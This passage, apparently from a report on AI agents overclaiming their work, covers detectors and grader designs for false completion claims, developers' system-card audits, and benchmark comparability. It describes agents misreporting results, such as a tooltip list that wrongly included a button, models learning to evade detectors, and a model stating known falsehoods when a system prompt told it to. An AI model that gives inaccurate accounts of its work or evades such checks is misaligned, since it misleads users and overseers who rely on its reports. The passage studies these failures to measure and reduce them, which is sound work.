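Using a detector to train models is riskier because, as Yang and colleagues warn, a model may learn to evade it. Rewarding a model for avoiding false claims also favours omissions like Grok-4.6's in OverclaimBench. Yang and colleagues suggest giving a grader three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The grader should give the work the same credit each time but score the accurate report highest. In one of their cases, an agent listed seven places where it said it had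 added a tooltip, but one of them, a button, was wrong. An accurate correction would remove only the button from the list, since withdrawing the whole claim would hide useful work.

Agents could also write more specific reports without new training. For the plugin test, Yang and colleagues propose reporting that the plugin had started with a mock client and that startup in the actual program remained to be checked. The user would then have known what to test next. No one has yet tested whether such wording changes what users do.

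### Developers' own audits

Anthropic and OpenAI also audit their models for false reports and publish the findings in system cards. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 cards, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company looks for in coding traffic. The companies are well placed to measure this because they can examine real use and reasoning that outsiders don't see.

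Such scores may not be comparable even if two cards use similar names for the fault, because they may be shares of different things. Tests also change between versions, so a difference between an old score and a new one may come from the test. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it corrected the card's results on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration.

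The reliability of a model's claims of checking also depends on its instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It also found that the model more often followed system prompts, the instructions a developer sets for a product, when they told it to say things it knew to be false. For instance, a shop could tell its assistant to assure every customer that it has double-checked their order. OverclaimBench uses neutral prompts, so it does not measure how readily a model makes such a claim on request.
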